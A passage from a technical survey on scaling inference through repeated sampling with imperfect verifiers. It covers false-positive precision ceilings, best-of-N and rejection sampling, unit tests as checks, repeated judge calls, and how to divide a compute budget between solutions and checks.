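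For example, let $p=5\%$, $t=90\%$ and $f=10\%$. Then $a=0.045$, $s=0.045+0.095=0.14$, and the ceiling on success is $0.045/0.14$, or 32%. Going from 10 samples to 100 raises coverage from 40% to 99%, but raises success only from 25% to 32%.

False positives hardly matter when there are very few samples. With two samples, this system succeeds 8.4% of the time, compared with 8.8% if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer. Iyengar proves that the loss from false positives is at most $Nf$, so it can only become large once $N$ is large enough for the verifier to accept some wrong candidates.

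Rejecting right answers hurts most when $N$ is small. With one sample, the success rate is $tp$, which is less than the $p$ the system would get without a verifier. Iyengar found this effect when a language model scored a software agent's patches on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, discarding every patch that scored below 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a rejected patch.

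The formula applies to a single problem, so, as with coverage, the ceiling has to be calculated for each problem and then averaged. With the verifier above, a problem that the model solves half the time has a ceiling of 90%, and one that it solves 1% of the time has a ceiling of 8%, for an average of 49%. Putting the average $p$ of 25.5% into the formula instead gives 75%, which is far too high.

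Forecasts that ignore the ceiling can be far off. Iyengar also used his 32-sample pilots to predict success with a simulated verifier. A power law fitted to the pilot was off by 7.6 percentage points on average, because it keeps rising past the ceiling, while the success formula was off by 1.9. With the real public tests of CodeContests as the verifier, the power law was off by 2.8 points and the formula by 2.1.

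The derivation assumes that candidates for the same problem are independent. If a model keeps producing the same wrong answer and the verifier accepts it every time, $f$ for that problem can be close to 1 and the ceiling can be close to $p$.

### Rare right answers need a stricter verifier

Dividing the top and bottom of $a/s$ by $tp$ shows what the ceiling depends on:

$$\frac{a}{s} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{f}{t}\cdot\dfrac{1-p}{p}}$$

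Only the ratio $f/t$ and the odds of a right answer matter. To reach a ceiling of $c$, the false-positive rate can be at most

$$f = t\cdot\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is close to 1, so the tolerable false-positive rate is nearly proportional to $p$. The table assumes that the verifier accepts 90% of right answers.

| Chance that one sample is right | Ceiling if $f$ = 10% | Largest $f$ for a 50% ceiling | Largest $f$ for a 90% ceiling |
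|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 69% | 23% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 32% | 4.7% | 0.53% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.91% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, it needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. To pick a correct answer from these samples nine times in ten, the verifier can accept only one in 10,000 wrong answers. So the problems where heavy sampling is most useful also need the most accurate verifier.

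As expected, human graders found that accepted maths solutions were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted a solution, and had experts regrade the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of them wrong on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. Language-model judges missed many of these errors. On the problems that took five to eight attempts, one marked 24% of the solutions wrong and another 13%.

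This rise is much gentler than the formula gives for a constant $f$. If the verifier accepts every right answer, and 28% of accepted solutions are wrong when it passes half of all attempts, then 84% of accepted solutions should be wrong when it passes a quarter. The number of attempts is only a rough measure of how often a model passes, which probably explains some of the difference. The verifier may also accept a smaller share of the wrong solutions on harder problems.

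A stricter verifier lowers $f$ but usually lowers $t$ too, and whether this helps depends on $N$. The next table keeps $p$ at 5% and compares the verifier from the first example with a strict one that accepts 30% of right answers and 0.1% of wrong ones.

| Samples | Coverage | Success, lenient verifier | Success, strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 14% |
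| 100 | 99% | 32% | 75% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 32% | 94% |

This makes it hard to rank verifiers by any single number. One common summary, Youden's index, is $t-f$. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive how far a sampler that returns the first accepted answer falls short of the best possible one, and the shortfall depends on this index. In the notation used here, their result means that the gain over a single sample, once the sampler has found an accepted answer, is

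$$\frac{a}{s}-p = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{s}$$

The index is 0.8 for the lenient verifier and about 0.3 for the strict one. But the strict verifier accepts far fewer candidates, so its $s$ is about a ninth as large, and its index divided by $s$ is higher than the lenient one's.

Another way to lower $f$ is to add a second check that catches different mistakes. In the 5% example, a second filter that passes 95% of right answers and only 5% of the wrong answers that got through the first would lower $f$ to 0.5% and raise the ceiling from 32% to 90%. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, use a filter of this kind with small language models. The model writes code to recompute a solution's arithmetic, an interpreter runs it, and a reward model scores only the solutions that pass. They prove, for a simplified case with two possible answers, that accepting fewer wrong answers raises the accuracy of best-of-N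 at every $N$ of two or more. On MATH, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model using the method outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one. Repeating the first check would help less than adding a different one, because a check often makes the same error again on the same candidate.

### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest verifier score and applies no threshold. As $N$ grows, that candidate comes from higher in the score range, so accuracy is limited by the verifier's precision at the very top of the range rather than by its average precision over accepted candidates.

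For scores that fall into a few ordered levels, Iyengar gives an exact formula. Let $R_b$ be the chance that one candidate scores at level $b$ or below, and $\pi_b$ the share of candidates at level $b$ that are right. The best of $N$ candidates is at level $b$ with probability $R_b^N-R_{b-1}^N$, so

$$P_N = \sum_b \left(R_b^N-R_{b-1}^N\right)\pi_b$$

To see what can happen, split the lenient verifier's accepted candidates into "good" and "excellent", again with $p=5\%$.

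| Score | Share of right candidates | Share of wrong candidates | Precision at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 2% | 1% | 9.5% |
| Good | 88% | 9% | 34% |
| Poor | 10% | 90% | 0.6% |

Best-of-N is right 24% of the time with 10 samples and 28% with about 20. Its accuracy then falls to 18% at 100 samples and about 10% at 1,000, even though the samples by then almost always include a right answer. Only one wrong answer in a hundred scores "excellent", but with enough samples one of them nearly always turns up, and it outranks every right answer that scores only "good". Cobbe and colleagues gave the same explanation in 2021 for the drop in accuracy they saw beyond 400 candidates.

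If the verifier's top scores are its most reliable ones, choosing the highest-scoring answer works better than choosing at random among answers above a threshold. Iyengar found that, with 2 to 16 attempts per issue, returning the software agent's top-scoring patch resolved more issues than any of the fixed thresholds. Whether the top scores are the most reliable has to be measured, which is difficult because there are few extreme scores. When Iyengar replaced the observed extremes with a bell curve fitted to the same data, his forecast went from 5 points too high to 7 points too low.

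### What the ROC curve determines

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) compares best-of-N, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers, with rejection sampling, which draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. The paper proves that, for a given question, the accuracy of both methods depends only on the generator's accuracy $p$ and the verifier's ROC curve. This curve plots the true-positive rate $t$ against the false-positive rate $f$ as the threshold moves from the strictest, at the bottom left, to the most lenient, at the top right.

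Rejection sampling draws $1/s$ candidates on average, and its accuracy is the precision $a/s$. With a very strict threshold, both $t$ and $f$ approach zero, and their ratio approaches the slope $m$ of the ROC curve at its bottom-left corner. The accuracy therefore approaches

$$\frac{mp}{mp+(1-p)}$$

Best-of-N has the same limit. In the example with three score levels, the slope at the corner is $2\%/1\%=2$, so the formula gives a limit of $0.10/1.05$, or 9.5%, which is the precision of the "excellent" level. At $p=5\%$, a limit of 90% requires a slope of 171, meaning that a right answer must be 171 times as likely as a wrong one to get the top score.

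Dorner and colleagues also prove, under weak assumptions, that rejection sampling is more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of samples. In the same example, a system that stops at the first candidate rated "good" or better draws 7.1 samples on average and is right 32% of the time, compared with about 21% for best-of-7. Rejection sampling uses fewer samples on questions where an acceptable answer comes early, so it can use more on the others. However, an operator can set the budget only indirectly, through the threshold, and the draws are hard to run in parallel because each depends on the verdict before it. It can also take a long time, since about one question in twenty in the example needs more than 20 draws.

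The other main result is that accuracy at small budgets does not determine accuracy at large ones. Accuracy at small budgets depends on the top-right corner of the verifier's ROC curve, accuracy at large budgets depends on the bottom-left, and the shape of one corner reveals little about the other. For example, suppose two verifiers both accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The first also gives a top grade to half of the right answers and no wrong ones, while the second gives its top grade to 1% of wrong answers and no right ones. Rejection sampling performs identically with both up to an average of 7.1 samples. If the operator then accepts only top-graded answers, the first verifier always selects a right answer, after 40 samples on average, and the second always selects a wrong one, after 105.

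Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever accuracies have been observed up to some sample budget, some verifiers consistent with them eventually fall to 0% accuracy as the number of samples grows, while others reach 100%. If the verifier's ROC curve is concave, as it is when higher scores are always more reliable, accuracy cannot fall with more samples, but it may stay the same or rise to 100%. Their experiments on GSM8K and MATH, with Qwen and Llama models as verifiers, agreed with both results. On one GSM8K question, two verifiers had the same accuracy with few samples but different accuracies with more.

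This result applies to forecasts made from observed accuracies alone. An operator can still make a forecast after labelling enough candidates to estimate the top of the score range, or by assuming a particular shape for it.

### When wrong answers have the wider spread of scores

One such assumption is that the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The highest of $n$ draws from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is roughly

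$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

At small $n$ the means matter most, and right answers usually have the higher mean. As $n$ grows, the term with $\sigma$ takes over. If wrong answers have the wider spread, their best score eventually overtakes that of the right answers, and accuracy falls towards zero. Setting the two expressions equal gives $n^\star$, the approximate number of samples at which this happens. With $c$ for correct answers and $w$ for wrong ones, its logarithm is

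$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

When the means differ by 1.5 and the spreads are 1.5 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones, $n^\star$ is about 90. If the spread for wrong answers is 1.25, $n^\star$ is about 66 million, so small errors in the spreads can greatly change the estimated turning point. The formula also leaves out $p$. When right answers are rare, the best wrong answer comes from many more draws than the best right one, so wrong answers overtake right ones at a smaller $n$.

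If right answers' scores have the wider spread, accuracy rises towards 100% as $N$ grows, even if it falls at first because their mean is lower. But the error shrinks only as a power of $N$, whereas with a perfect verifier it shrinks exponentially.

To see which case is common, Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had released, covering 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had a wider spread of scores, especially with five of the six reward models. When both are true, best-of-N improves at first and then gets worse as N grows.

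They also tried to detect the turning point without an answer key. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores of the candidates so far, treats the higher curve as the right answers, and stops once it has drawn more than the estimated $n^\star$ samples, with a minimum of 32. On problems where accuracy does fall, the method beat ordinary best-of-N and used fewer samples. On problems where accuracy keeps rising, it didn't help. The method assumes that right answers score higher on average, so on a problem where the verifier scores a common mistake higher, it would treat the wrong answers as right.

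### Graded quality

Some answers are better or worse instead of simply right or wrong, for example essays, or programs that pass some of their tests. For these, the limit comes from how closely the verifier's scores follow true quality. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive a simple formula for the case where true quality $G$ and the verifier's score $P$ both follow bell curves and have correlation $\rho$. With both measured in standard deviations from their averages, quality splits into a part that follows the score and a part that is unrelated to it:

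$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

Best-of-N selects on $P$ alone, so the unrelated part $Z$ averages zero for the candidate it returns. What remains is the correlation times the expected highest score:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)\right]$$

The expected maximum of 10 draws from a standard bell curve is 1.54, of 100 draws 2.51 and of 1,000 draws 3.24. With those numbers of candidates, a verifier with a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ improves quality by 0.77, 1.25 and 1.62 standard deviations, half of what a perfect one achieves. It needs between 500 and 600 candidates to match a perfect verifier with 10. Reddy and Karmakar also give an approximation for very large $N$, in which the weaker verifier needs $N^{1/\rho^2}$ candidates to match a perfect one with $N$. For $N = 10$ this gives 10,000, so the approximation is unreliable at ordinary sample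 sizes. They found it up to 24 times too high.

In this model, more samples always help, though more slowly, but real verifiers can do better or worse than it predicts. Reddy and Karmakar tested learned verifiers on small synthetic programs, whose true quality can be measured by running them. With 4,096 candidates, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.50 chose programs with only 32% of the quality of those a perfect verifier chose. In a simpler set of programs, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to little more than that of a random program by 2,048. With a stronger verifier, quality was still improving at 4,096, so a decline isn't inevitable with this many candidates.

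With real code and a language-model judge, the correlation was only about 0.12, yet the program the judge chose from 32 had 74% of the quality of the best one. Part of the reason is that this percentage includes the quality a randomly chosen program would already have. The judge also gave many programs nearly the same score, which lowers an ordinary correlation but has less effect on how good the top-scoring program is. Since best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, Reddy and Karmakar replaced the ordinary correlation with one based on ranks and simulated the selection from the observed distribution of quality. The median error of the predictions for the judge was then about 4%, but the predictions for the synthetic programs remained much less accurate.

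The stronger of two judges lost less of the best available quality as the number of candidates, $N$, grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 generated the programs and served as the weaker judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger judge. On 60 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, the weaker judge's share of the best available quality fell from 84% to 73% as $N$ rose from 2 to 32. The stronger judge's share fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be chance.

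A judge can greatly overrate a program even when the model isn't trying to deceive the judge. In 13% of the problems where candidates differed in quality, the 32 ordinary samples included a program that the weaker judge scored at 0.8 or more but whose true quality was 0.2 or less.

### Unit tests as verifiers

Programming benchmarks provided stronger evidence that false positives limit sampling in practice. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with a few unit tests each. Other researchers had already extended both with much more thorough tests. Stroebl and colleagues accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used the extended tests to check which of those were correct. They sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

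The programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones had ordinary bugs. One was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted every number to an integer, which the original tests missed because they used only integers. Others failed on an empty list or were too slow on large inputs. Some tasks were ambiguous about such cases, so a few of the programs counted as wrong may have followed a reasonable reading of the task.

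Among the programs that passed, a larger share were wrong when the model was weaker. This leads to a simple condition for when sampling cannot close the gap between two models:

$$P_{\text{strong}}(\text{right}) > P_{\text{weak}}(\text{right}\mid\text{passes the tests})$$

The right-hand side is the weak model's precision ceiling. When the condition holds, one attempt by the strong model beats any number of attempts by the weak model checked with those tests. Stroebl and colleagues found this for several models relative to GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests. Better tests would raise the ceiling, so the limit depends on both the model and the tests.

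They then added a penalty for returning a wrong program. A right program scored 1, returning nothing scored 0, and a wrong program lost a set amount. Even when computation carried no penalty, the best number of attempts was often small. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong program, it was five or fewer for all four models they examined, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

This is a little surprising, because on a single problem an accepted program is as likely to be right on the fiftieth attempt as on the first, so the success formula gives no reason to stop after a few attempts. When problems differ in difficulty, though, the easy ones produce an accepted program quickly, and later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. Say half the problems have $p=50\%$ and half $p=5\%$, with the same verifier as before ($t=90\%$, $f=10\%$), and an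 accepted program scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong. Accepted programs are right 90% of the time on the easy problems and 32% on the hard ones. The average reward per problem is 0.18 with one attempt, peaks at 0.29 with four, and falls to 0.22 with unlimited attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues report that the best number of samples was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, particularly when the penalty for a wrong program was small. They couldn't explain the difference. The models and tasks are also old, but the argument about mixed difficulty doesn't depend on them.

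### Stronger generators and fixed checks

In 2026, Iyengar repeated the analysis on the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released and measured the false-positive rate $f$ itself, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests. On HumanEval, $f$ rose with the strength of the generator, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and the 17 models ranked almost the same by $f$ as by accuracy. The two rankings matched nearly as closely for ten models on MBPP, and the order was the same on the public tests of CodeContests.

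This is consistent with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong, because the two percentages have different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues counted wrong programs as a share of those that passed, and Iyengar counted passing programs as a share of those that were wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 5% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If every right program passes, 22% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that the ceiling on its accuracy is still higher.

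The value of $f$ probably rises because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right, failing only on unusual inputs, which a short test suite doesn't include. On problems where both models are right equally often, the stronger model would have the lower ceiling because its mistakes are subtler.

When a verifier gives scores, a larger model's wrong answers appear to pass more often mostly because of where the threshold is set. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers to MATH-500 problems from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19 reward models. He then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers now passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give, because the reward models had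 scored all of its answers higher, both right and wrong. Unit tests return only pass or fail, so there is no threshold to move, and the remedy is to write more tests. The comparison covers only two Llama models, so another pair of generators might show an effect that separate thresholds don't remove.

An operator who switches to a stronger generator therefore has to measure the verifier's error rates again on the new generator's answers. Recalibration helps only systems that use a threshold. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate from one pool, so raising or rescaling all the scores in the same way doesn't change which candidate it picks.

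## What checking costs and how to divide a fixed budget

A stricter verifier raises the precision ceiling but usually takes more compute, which leaves less of a fixed budget for drawing candidates. Suppose a system draws $N$ candidates and a generative verifier checks each one $M$ times. If a check is about as long as a solution, the system writes $N$ solutions and $NM$ checks, or $N(1+M)$ long texts per problem. With 32 candidates and two checks each, that makes 96 texts, only 32 of which are candidate answers.

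### The bill for 32 candidates

Montgomery and colleagues also measured the compute that each kind of verifier uses on AIME 2025. They compared their small discriminative verifier with a generative one, Heimdall, a version of the same 32-billion-parameter generator that other researchers trained to check solutions. On an average problem, generating 32 candidates took $2.0\times10^{16}$ FLOPs. Scoring them all with the discriminative verifier took $4.1\times10^{14}$, and checking them all once with Heimdall took $3.1\times10^{16}$. The cost of generative checking grows in proportion to $M$, which gives these totals:

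| Work on one problem | Total FLOPs | Multiple of generation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Generate 32 candidates and vote | $2.0\times10^{16}$ | 1 |
| Generate, then score once (discriminative) | $2.04\times10^{16}$ | 1.02 |
| Generate, then check once (generative) | $5.1\times10^{16}$ | 2.6 |
| Generate, then check twice (generative) | $8.2\times10^{16}$ | 4.1 |
| Generate, then check 32 times (generative) | $1.0\times10^{18}$ | 51 |

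The difference is larger in seconds, because a model reads text much faster than it writes it. On a single Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU, generating 32 candidates took 24 minutes, computing the discriminative scores took 1.66 seconds, and running two generative checks per candidate took 57 minutes. The first few extra candidates add very little time for someone who has a GPU to themselves. Generating one candidate took 273 seconds, and generating four took 288.

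With one check per candidate, Heimdall trailed the discriminative verifier at every pool size up to 128, when both combined their scores with the vote. Heimdall did best with two checks per candidate, which put it ahead at budgets above $2.2\times10^{16}$ FLOPs per problem, or 22.5 minutes. At that budget, a system can generate eight or nine candidates and check each twice, or generate about 34 and score them with the discriminative verifier. Past that point, more candidates add little, so extra compute is more useful for better checking.

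The largest lead that Montgomery and colleagues report for the faster discriminative system over Heimdall, 15.3 points, is at a budget of 13.8 minutes. By their timings, Heimdall needs that long to check a single candidate twice, so it had only one candidate, while the discriminative system had time for 16. At 15.7 minutes Heimdall could handle four candidates, and the lead shrank to 2.8 points.

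### Repeating a check

An operator can also make a verifier stricter by running it several times on each candidate and taking the majority verdict. Take the verifier from the previous section, which accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a model that is right 5% of the time. If the checks err independently, the binomial distribution gives the error rates of the majority:

| Checks per candidate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision ceiling |
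|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 65% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 0.86% | 86% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 0.27% | 95% |

Bayes' rule shows how many checks a problem needs. With this verifier, each acceptance multiplies a candidate's odds of being right by $0.9/0.1=9$, and each rejection divides them by 9, so only the lead of acceptances over rejections matters. A candidate starts at odds of 1 to 19. To be 90% sure of it, the system needs odds of 9 to 1, which is 171 times higher, so a lead of three acceptances is enough ($9^3=729$). For small $p$, the lead required is roughly

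$$d \approx \frac{\ln(9/p)}{\ln 9}$$

The number of checks needed per candidate grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. The number of candidates grows much faster, in proportion to $1/p$, because the pool has to contain a right answer. If every candidate gets the same number of checks, the total therefore grows like $\frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{1}{p}$.

### Dropping candidates in stages

Most of those checks are wasted on wrong candidates that had already failed their first check. The system could instead keep checking a candidate, dropping it once rejections outnumber acceptances by one and returning it once acceptances lead by $d$. The next table compares this rule with a fixed majority vote, using the same verifier. Each fixed number of votes and each lead $d$ is the smallest that makes returned answers right at least 90% of the time. The counts are averages up to the first accepted candidate.

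| Chance that one sample is right | Fixed checks each | Candidates and total checks, fixed | Lead $d$ | Candidates and total checks, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 19 and 133 | 3 | 22 and 29 |
| 1% | 9 | 92 and 828 | 4 | 111 and 142 |
| 0.1% | 13 | 910 and 11,800 | 5 | 1,106 and 1,387 |

The staged rule uses about 1.3 checks per candidate at every level of difficulty. It needs more candidates because it drops 11% of the right ones, nearly all at the first check. It is also a little more accurate than the fixed rule, at 97–99% compared with 91–95%.

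Statisticians study this trade-off as a puzzle about coins. A bag holds endless coins, a small share of which are biased towards heads, and the player wants to find a biased one in as few flips as possible. The coins correspond to candidates and the flips to checks. Chandrasekaran and Karp (2012), in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips*, gave a strategy that is optimal when the player knows the biases and how rare the good coins are. Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, proved that flipping every coin the same number of times is worse even if the player picks the best possible number. Leaving out factors that depend on the verifier and on the tolerated error, the two costs are

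$$\text{fixed: } \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{1}{p}\qquad\qquad \text{staged: } \frac{1}{p}+\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

The logarithm multiplies the number of checks the fixed rule needs but is only added to the number the staged rule needs, since only the few promising candidates need a long series of checks. Jamieson and colleagues also gave near-optimal strategies that don't require knowing the biases or the rarity, which is useful because an operator seldom knows $p$ for a new question.

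### Checks that repeat the same mistake

All of this assumes that a second check of the same candidate is as informative as the first. Iyengar drops this assumption by giving each candidate its own propensity $q$, the chance that a single check accepts it. With very many checks, a majority vote accepts every candidate whose $q$ is above one half and rejects the rest, so extra checks can't correct a mistake that the verifier makes most of the time.

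For example, suppose one wrong candidate in twenty contains an error that the verifier overlooks 90% of the time, and the verifier accepts the other wrong candidates 5.8% of the time. The overall false-positive rate is still 10%, but a majority of seven checks now accepts 5% of wrong answers instead of 0.27%. This lowers the ceiling for $p=5\%$ from 95% to 51%, and the ceiling would still be 51% with seven hundred checks.

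Real judges behave like this on some benchmarks. As the section on the generation-verification gap described, a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers are accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Iyengar treated a call to one of these judges, picked at random, as a single check. Replacing one call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The precision ceiling depends on the ratio of the two rates, so it falls whenever the rate for wrong answers rises by the larger factor. That happened on 61% of the problems, and the success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

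On GPQA, the same nine calls helped. They cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions, and added 1.2 points of success with 4 candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. A forecast that used one average error rate for all questions predicted a gain of 10 points at 64 candidates, which was too high because it ignored the link between how hard a question is and how well the judges assess its answers. A forecast that used each question's own rates predicted 4.6.

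If a judge call takes as much compute as a solution, 64 candidates with nine calls each take as much compute as 640 solutions, compared with 128 for one call each. The 4.8-point gain therefore takes five times the compute.

### Two hundred candidates, fifty checks each

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) put nearly the whole budget into checking. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 candidates per question and checked each one 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the candidate as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looked for errors and judged it right or wrong. The system returned the candidate most often judged right. When the top three were within five percentage points and had different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

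| Questions solved | AIME 2024, exam II (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Voting, 200 candidates | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Voting, 1,000 candidates | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| 200 candidates, checks by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| 200 candidates, checks by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 | 456 | 119 | 84 |

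Each row comes from a single run, and 15 AIME problems is a very small sample, but the gains on LiveBench are too large to be luck. Checking worked best on problems where voting fails. On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 candidates answered 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. Checking scored the correct candidate at 98% and every candidate that answered 1 at 36% or less.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost from AIME, where each check used about 13,000 tokens. Checking 200 candidates 50 times each takes 130 million tokens, or about $650 per question at $5 per million. Generating the candidates costs at most about $8, since each was limited to 8,192 tokens. A version of staged dropping reduces the total to about $200. The model checks every candidate ten times, discards those with an average score below 0.2, keeps at most 15 candidates per final answer, and runs the full 50 checks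 on those that remain.

Using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much cheaper model, as the checker cuts the cost to $12 per question. As the table shows, the system then solved four fewer MATH problems than plain voting and one more LiveBench Math problem. It kept most of the original checker's gain over voting only on AIME, and part of it on LiveBench Reasoning.

Two findings help to explain why the compute-heavy version worked. First, the pairwise comparisons mattered a lot. Without them, the system solved 457 MATH problems, fewer than voting, and 125 LiveBench Math problems. Where two candidates disagree, the model can look for an error that it often misses when it reads one candidate alone. Second, on questions where the pool contained at least one right answer, selection became more accurate as the pool grew, even though there were more wrong candidates to reject. Zhao and colleagues think this is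 because a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer with a clean, well-justified solution, which is easier to recognise. In the terms of the previous section, right answers here reach the top of the score range more readily than wrong ones.

It doesn't seem to carry over to every model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested self-verification of this kind with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on their four benchmarks. It averaged 66.9%, 1.5 points below taking the first sample and 5.3 below voting.

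### Solutions or checks?

Papers on generative verifiers often compare them with voting at the same number of candidates, which leaves out the cost of the checks. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared them at the same total compute. If a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each cost

$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

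in units of one solution. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write checks and allowed it up to twice as many tokens per check as per solution, so $\lambda=2$. On MATH, the trained verifier with 32 checks matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, which sounds like a fourfold saving. But each solution with its 32 checks costs 65 units, so the total is about 16 times higher. With a better choice of $V$, the verifier still needed 8 times the compute to match voting.

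| Model (solves and checks) | Benchmark | Compute to match voting's best | Gain over voting's best | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to check | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to check | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to check | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
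| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on MATH | AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |

The multiples are relative to the compute at which voting reaches its best accuracy. The gains at the high end are small and so are the test sets, so 1.7% on MATH is about two of the 128 problems. The general pattern is more reliable, because it appears for every model that Singhi and colleagues tried. Voting is better at low budgets, and checks become the better use of compute only after voting stops improving. Checks help most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. The quality of the checks also matters. The 8-billion-parameter model needed up to 16 times less compute to reach a given accuracy after it was trained to check than when it was only prompted to.

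Singhi and colleagues then asked how to split a budget that is large enough for checks. They sampled up to 128 solutions per problem and up to 128 checks per solution, found the most accurate split at each budget, and fitted power laws to the results:

$$S_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.57},\qquad V_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.39}$$

With ten times the budget, the best system draws about 3.7 times as many solutions and checks each one about 2.5 times as often. In the calculation for independent checks, the best number of solutions also grows faster than the number of checks per solution, but the checks grow only logarithmically. The exponents were fitted across problems of mixed difficulty, with the same number of checks for every solution, so they are probably best read as a summary of this range of budgets.

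### Planning from a labelled pilot

Iyengar tested whether any fixed rule of this kind holds across settings, and compared the rules with a planner that chooses a split from measurements. The planner works as follows:

1. Draw a pilot of samples, typically 8 to 64 per problem, on a set of problems with known answers, and run the verifier on them.
2. Estimate from the pilot how success rates vary between problems, how much the available models fail on the same problems, and how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, including on repeated calls.
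3. For every combination of models, sample counts, and checks or thresholds that fits the budget, predict success with the formula behind the precision ceiling.
4. Use the combination with the highest prediction on new problems.

The next table shows how many percentage points, on average, each method fell short of the best split in hindsight. For each fixed rule, it gives a setting where the rule did badly and the planner's result there.

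| Fixed rule | Setting | Points lost by the rule | Points lost by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest model | MATH, simulated verifier | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| Use the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost | MATH, simulated verifier | 19.8 | 0.5 |
| Singhi and colleagues' exponents | GPQA, language-model judges | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| One check per candidate | GPQA, language-model judges | 2.6 | 0.02 |
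| Nine checks per candidate | GPQA, language-model judges | 3.8 | 0.02 |
| Accept patches that score above 0.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.6 | 0.3 |

The 12-point loss for the strongest model is a little artificial. The smallest budgets didn't cover even one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model, so the rule returned nothing, which an operator would notice at once. The planner instead drew three samples from an 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. Iyengar's version of the exponents rule lost 12 points on MATH for the same reason. That loss is weak evidence about the original finding, which concerned one model dividing its compute between solving and checking. On MATH-500 and on CodeContests with a simulated verifier, the exponents rule matched the planner or did very slightly better.

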